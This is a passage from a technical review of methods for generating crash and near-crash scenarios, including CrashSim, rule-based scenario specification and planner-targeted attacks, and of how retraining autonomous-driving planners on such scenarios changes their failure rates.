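Removing either the crash library or GPT-4o made CrashSim's scenarios less like real crashes. In real crashes, the emergency response took up 32 percent of the sequence before impact. It took up 22 percent in CrashSim's scenarios, but only 12 percent without the crash library. GPT-4o mainly improved the mix of crash types. About 9 percent of the scenarios would have to change category to match the real shares, compared with 28 percent without GPT-4o.

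Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it in closed loop. On a normalized performance scale, the best and worst planners differed by 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and by 0.58 on nuCrash. The learned planners mainly had more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones became unstable or failed to finish their routes.

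The wider range makes planners easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that they would rank the same on real roads. Peng and colleagues also don't describe checking whether a driver could have avoided each crash, so some failures may not be the planner's fault. The attackers' paths are fixed in advance, so if a planner slows down early, an attacker may pass harmlessly in front of it or behave in a way that no longer makes sense.

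### Writing a scenario as a rule

Zeng and colleagues describe each scenario in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Part of their rule for a braking lead vehicle requires that, starting at some moment between 0.8 and 2 seconds, the vehicle brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second. A program can turn this condition into a number:

margin = max over start times of [ min over the next second of (braking − 3.5) ]

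If the vehicle's braking drops to 3.1 m/s² even in its best second, the margin is −0.4 and the scenario fails. The program then adjusts the vehicle's path until the margin is no longer negative. The full method also scales each quantity so it can combine distances, speeds and accelerations.

The program first plans the attack against an ego vehicle that hasn't reacted. The ego vehicle must then keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. The program then holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for the smallest change to the ego vehicle's remaining path that avoids a crash.

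This separation is essential because when the researchers let the ego vehicle's safety conditions move the attacker too, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71 percent to 1 percent. The easiest way to prevent the crash was to move the attacker back. When they planned both paths together, 66 percent of scenarios were valid. But in 41 percent of those cut-ins, the attacker would have hit an ego vehicle that didn't react, although the rule required only an unsafe gap.

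The 71 percent comes from 400 attempts, 100 in each of the first four rows below. The baseline adds up hand-written goals, using weights the researchers tuned for each scenario type. Programs that share no code with the rules checked whether each result was valid.

| Scenario and source | Rules | Tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, CommonRoad | 52% | 38% |
| Braking lead vehicle, CommonRoad | 90% | 62% |
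| Cut-in, nuScenes | 69% | 63% |
| Braking lead vehicle, nuScenes | 73% | 67% |
| All four | 71% | 57% |

Most of the advantage comes from the CommonRoad scenes. On nuScenes, the gap is only 6 points for each scenario.

The researchers also tested whether the valid scenarios were fair. An ego vehicle that only braked in its lane, starting 0.6 seconds after the attack became observable, avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios and never needed to decelerate at more than 2.0 m/s². The collisions were therefore avoidable, but the scenarios were also rather easy.

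### Why turning and crossing scenarios mostly fail

In a broader test, Zeng and colleagues had a language model draft rules from descriptions of the 16 NHTSA scenario types that their data could express. At least one attempt produced a valid scenario for 11 of these types, which account for 46.9 percent of crashes. But only 38 of the 304 attempts across all 16 types succeeded.

| Crash type | Share of crashes | Valid attempts |
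|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes, same direction | 5.7% | 9 of 16 |
| Drifting, same direction | 1.6% | 7 of 24 |
| Lead vehicle stopped | 16.4% | 4 of 16 |
| Pedestrian without prior vehicle maneuver | 0.7% | 4 of 16 |
| Turning at a junction without signals | 7.3% | 4 of 24 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic, no signals | 3.2% | 2 of 16 |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 7.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic, with signals | 3.7% | 0 of 16 |
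| Straight crossing paths, no signals | 4.4% | 0 of 24 |
| Opposite direction without a maneuver | 2.1% | 0 of 24 |

Four of the 11 types have a single valid scenario. Requiring at least two would lower the crash share from 46.9 to 35.2 percent.

The drafted rules often required the attacker to stay within the ego vehicle's road from the start, which caused many of the failures. A car on a crossing street starts outside that road, so no path can satisfy the rule. In a related experiment with six language models, 543 failed attempts reached the path calculation, and 408 of them left at least one road condition unmet.

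Better drafting would solve only part of the problem, because hand-written rules also failed in most attempts. They produced valid scenarios with turning cars in 13 percent of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2 percent on CommonRoad, and with crossing pedestrians in 15 percent on nuScenes. The recordings contain few suitable junction scenes, and none in which a turning ego vehicle provides a usable starting point. This gap is serious because crossing-path crashes caused more lost functional years than any other group in the 2004 figures.

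It is also unclear how much the formal rules help when a language model writes them. Across all descriptions in the six-model experiment, the models produced 152 valid scenarios in 698 attempts when they wrote rules, compared with 100 when they wrote ordinary program code for the goals. But in the comparison the researchers had chosen in advance, the difference was only 4 percentage points, well within the uncertainty.

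### How severity changes the failure rate

Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 generated scenarios from each source. Both planners receive the positions of other road users directly instead of camera images. A planner failed if it had an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. Diffusion Planner failed in 6 percent of the nuScenes scenarios, compared with almost none of the same scenes before editing. Flow Planner failed in 17 percent, compared with 2 percent before editing.

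The researchers then used the stricter version of the lead-vehicle scenarios described earlier, which sets the threshold for required braking at 4 m/s². On matched CommonRoad cases, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 14 to 57 percent and Diffusion Planner's from 9 to 28 percent.

A failure rate on "safety-critical scenarios" therefore means little unless readers know how severe the scenarios were. A developer could lower the rate by generating milder emergencies, so a report should state how hard the ego vehicle had to brake.

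### Training on generated scenarios: the role of the gap

Peng and colleagues used a language model to diagnose the failures on nuCrash. The model attributed one learned planner's late braking behind slowing vehicles to too few training examples, and recommended adding more. Peng and colleagues left testing this for future work, but Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Diffusion Planner.

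The researchers continued the planner's training on its original data, with generated scenarios making up one ninth of the examples. Each example showed the planner a successful response to imitate. They used up to 1,121 different scenarios, all involving a cut-in or a braking lead vehicle on a highway. They repeated the training three times for each dataset and tested the resulting planners in closed loop.

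They also varied the examples' time headway, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed. At 80 km/h, a headway of 0.84 seconds is a gap of 19 meters, and 1.5 seconds is 33 meters. Progress in the table is the distance traveled relative to the human driver's, and it is compared with the progress of the planner that had no added data.

| Added training data | Typical smallest headway | Failures, 616 critical scenarios | Failures, 559 unedited scenes | Change in progress, unedited scenes |
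|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Unedited scenes | – | 40.5% | 4.9% | +0.013 |
| Generated scenarios | 0.84 s | 34.0% | 3.3% | −0.011 |
| The same, with a 1.5 s headway rule | 1.51 s | 26.7% | 1.8% | −0.037 |
| The same, with harder braking scenarios | 1.41 s | 24.2% | 1.8% | −0.042 |
| Baseline generator, 1 s headway goal | 1.25 s | 28.2% | 2.5% | −0.026 |
| Baseline generator, 1.5 s headway goal | 1.63 s | 21.7% | 1.6% | −0.045 |

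Adding the generated scenarios lowered the failure rate by 2.8 points. Having the ego vehicle keep a longer headway in those scenarios, with nothing else changed, lowered it by another 7.3 points. A longer headway also helped the baseline generator, which then had the lowest failure rate even though it produced fewer valid scenarios. The demonstrated response therefore mattered at least as much as the method used to generate the dangerous situations.

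The drawback was that the two planners trained with the 1.5-second headway rule drove more slowly, covering about 3 percent less distance on the unedited scenes. On 60 ordinary nuPlan recordings, though, every planner's progress stayed within 0.01 of the original and the failure rate didn't change.

Some of the improvement probably comes from more cautious driving before the emergency, since the planners trained on the baseline's scenarios drove slightly slower even before the attack began. Keeping more distance is a sensible way to avoid crashes, but it may not help in a test that starts with a short gap, as some of NHTSA's braking tests do.

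The comparison with no added data is also somewhat unfair. The researchers chose the critical test scenarios partly because the original planner, or the one with no added data, had failed or come close to the attacker in them. This bias doesn't affect comparisons among the planners trained on generated data. The pattern was similar on 640 scenarios from the baseline generator, where the failure rate fell from 55.3 percent with no added data to 53.4 percent with the generated scenarios, and to 46.5 percent with the longer headway.

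### Fifty scenes aimed at one planner

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) trained planners that work from camera images. They first examined crashes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that reconstructs real scenes as photorealistic images and adds a stationary, oncoming or side-approaching vehicle. One planner, DiffusionDrive, had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of its crashes, so it usually crashed because it planned a bad path.

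The researchers therefore wanted attacks that exploit each planner's own path choices. Searching with the real planner would have required a new video for every attempt, and each clip takes about 1.4 hours of processor time to produce. So they copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and trained a small adapter to feed it the positions of other road users. This let them test many attacks without producing video.

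For each recorded scene, a search program varied the timing and angle of the attack and kept the version that came closest to the ego vehicle. A second program searched for an escape path and rejected the scene if no path stayed 4 meters clear of the attacker after a 1-second reaction delay. This ruled out 15 percent of the attacks. The researchers then rendered 50 scenes per planner as video and trained the planner to follow the escape paths. They mixed these scenes with ordinary nuScenes scenes and left the planner's perception unchanged.

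The next table compares NeuroNCAP collision rates after training on different sets of 50 scenes.

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small deviations, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted attackers | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attackers not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attackers aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
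| Attackers aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Aiming the scenes at the planner clearly helped DiffusionDrive, which improved by 18.3 points when it trained on its own scenes but only 6.7 when it trained on SparseDrive's. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's, so most of its gain didn't depend on the targeting. SparseDrive also handled frontal encounters better after training on the untargeted attackers, scoring 4.28 out of 5 compared with 4.01.

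The response in the examples also affected the collision rate. When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted attackers but replaced the original responses with their own escape paths, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 percent, which accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the scripted and the targeted scenes.

On ordinary nuScenes driving, both planners' collision rates stayed below 0.1 percent. The average distance from the human path rose from 0.574 to 0.580 meters for DiffusionDrive and from 0.609 to 0.668 meters for SparseDrive, though SparseDrive's result varied a lot between training runs. These are open-loop measurements, so they could largely miss a planner that had learned to brake unnecessarily. A closed-loop test on unedited scenes, like the one by Zeng and colleagues, would be a better check.

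### Larger simulated datasets and crash videos

Fifty scenes is very few compared with SimScale's 147,000 simulated scenes, which are based on recorded drives. In SimScale's examples, the ego vehicle recovers after deviating from its path, so they address the growth of small errors more than dangerous behavior by other road users. The recovery scenes in the table above use a similar idea, but a test with 50 of them provides little evidence about the effect of 147,000.

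*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a camera-based planner whose score on the standard NAVSIM test rose from 94.8 to 95.3 with simulated data, probably SimScale's. Human drivers score 94.8. The planner learned by imitating another program rather than human paths. That program had learned by trial and error in simulations built from nuPlan recordings, where some background vehicles braked suddenly in front of it.

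A half-point gain on NAVSIM is weak evidence that a planner handles emergencies better. The test consists mostly of ordinary driving, and a planner with no view of current traffic has scored above 91 on it.

Stoler and colleagues used crash videos in *RCG* to choose more realistic attackers. They trained a model to place similar driving behavior close together, first with ordinary recordings and then with the 144 crash scenarios they selected from surveillance footage. The model could then pick the path most like real unsafe behavior from many possible attacker paths. They added the model to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL.

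Driving agents trained against the resulting attackers completed more scenarios successfully, with an average improvement of 9.2 percent across seven test settings. The crash paths are approximate because software estimated the vehicles' positions and distances from fixed-camera video. They still improved the choice of attacker, which suggests that a small amount of imperfect crash data can be useful.

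### From simulation to the road

A planner trained on generated video might learn the flaws in the images instead of the danger. Seyam and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the planner's perception unchanged and testing with a different rendering method than in training. The improvement across the two methods is good evidence that the planners didn't merely adapt to one renderer. But the training and test scenes all came from nuScenes, so the results don't show whether the gain would carry over to other cameras or cities. Planners that receive exact positions avoid the rendering problem, but their tests can't show whether a camera would have detected the attacker in time.

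The attackers' behavior may also be wrong. The accelerations of Zeng and colleagues' generated attackers typically differ from those in recorded driving by about 1 m/s², while random halves of the recordings differ from each other by 0.1 to 0.15 m/s². Some difference is inevitable because ordinary recordings contain few attacks. Real crashes are a better standard, but CrashSim's drivers still spend less time on an emergency response than drivers in real crashes do.

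Of these generators, CrashSim has been compared most directly with real crashes, but the comparison is partly circular. CrashSim copies motion from reconstructed SHRP2 crashes and is given the real proportions of each crash type, and Peng and colleagues then compare its output with the same kinds of data. They don't describe keeping any crashes out of the generator for testing. The agreement shows that CrashSim can transfer crash behavior to new scenes, but not that it can predict what an unfamiliar crash looks like.

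Limits built into a scenario generator can remove emergencies that a developer needs. Zeng and colleagues cap the ego vehicle's braking at 4.5 m/s². From 80 km/h, stopping at that rate takes 55 meters, while a hard stop on dry pavement takes 31. If a stopped vehicle comes into view 45 meters ahead and the ego vehicle can't swerve, the method would class the crash as unavoidable, even though a car that braked hard within half a second could stop in time.

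Other scenarios are missing entirely, and generating more scenes with the same tools won't add them. CrashSim generates only vehicles, and the targeted scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists as attackers. Simulating red-light running requires a record of the traffic signals. Simulating a car sliding off an icy bend requires a model of tire grip, which simple models of vehicle motion leave out.

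A stronger check would use reconstructed crashes that played no part in building the generator. Researchers would put the original and retrained planners in the ego vehicle's place a few seconds before impact and compare how often each crashed. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Seyam and colleagues report such a test of their retrained planners. Reliably detecting a drop in the crash rate from 40 to 30 percent would take roughly 350 reconstructed crashes for each version of the planner, or fewer if both versions faced the same ones. SHRP2 might supply enough events for common conflicts between vehicles, especially if near-crashes count, but probably not for rarer types such as pedestrian crashes.
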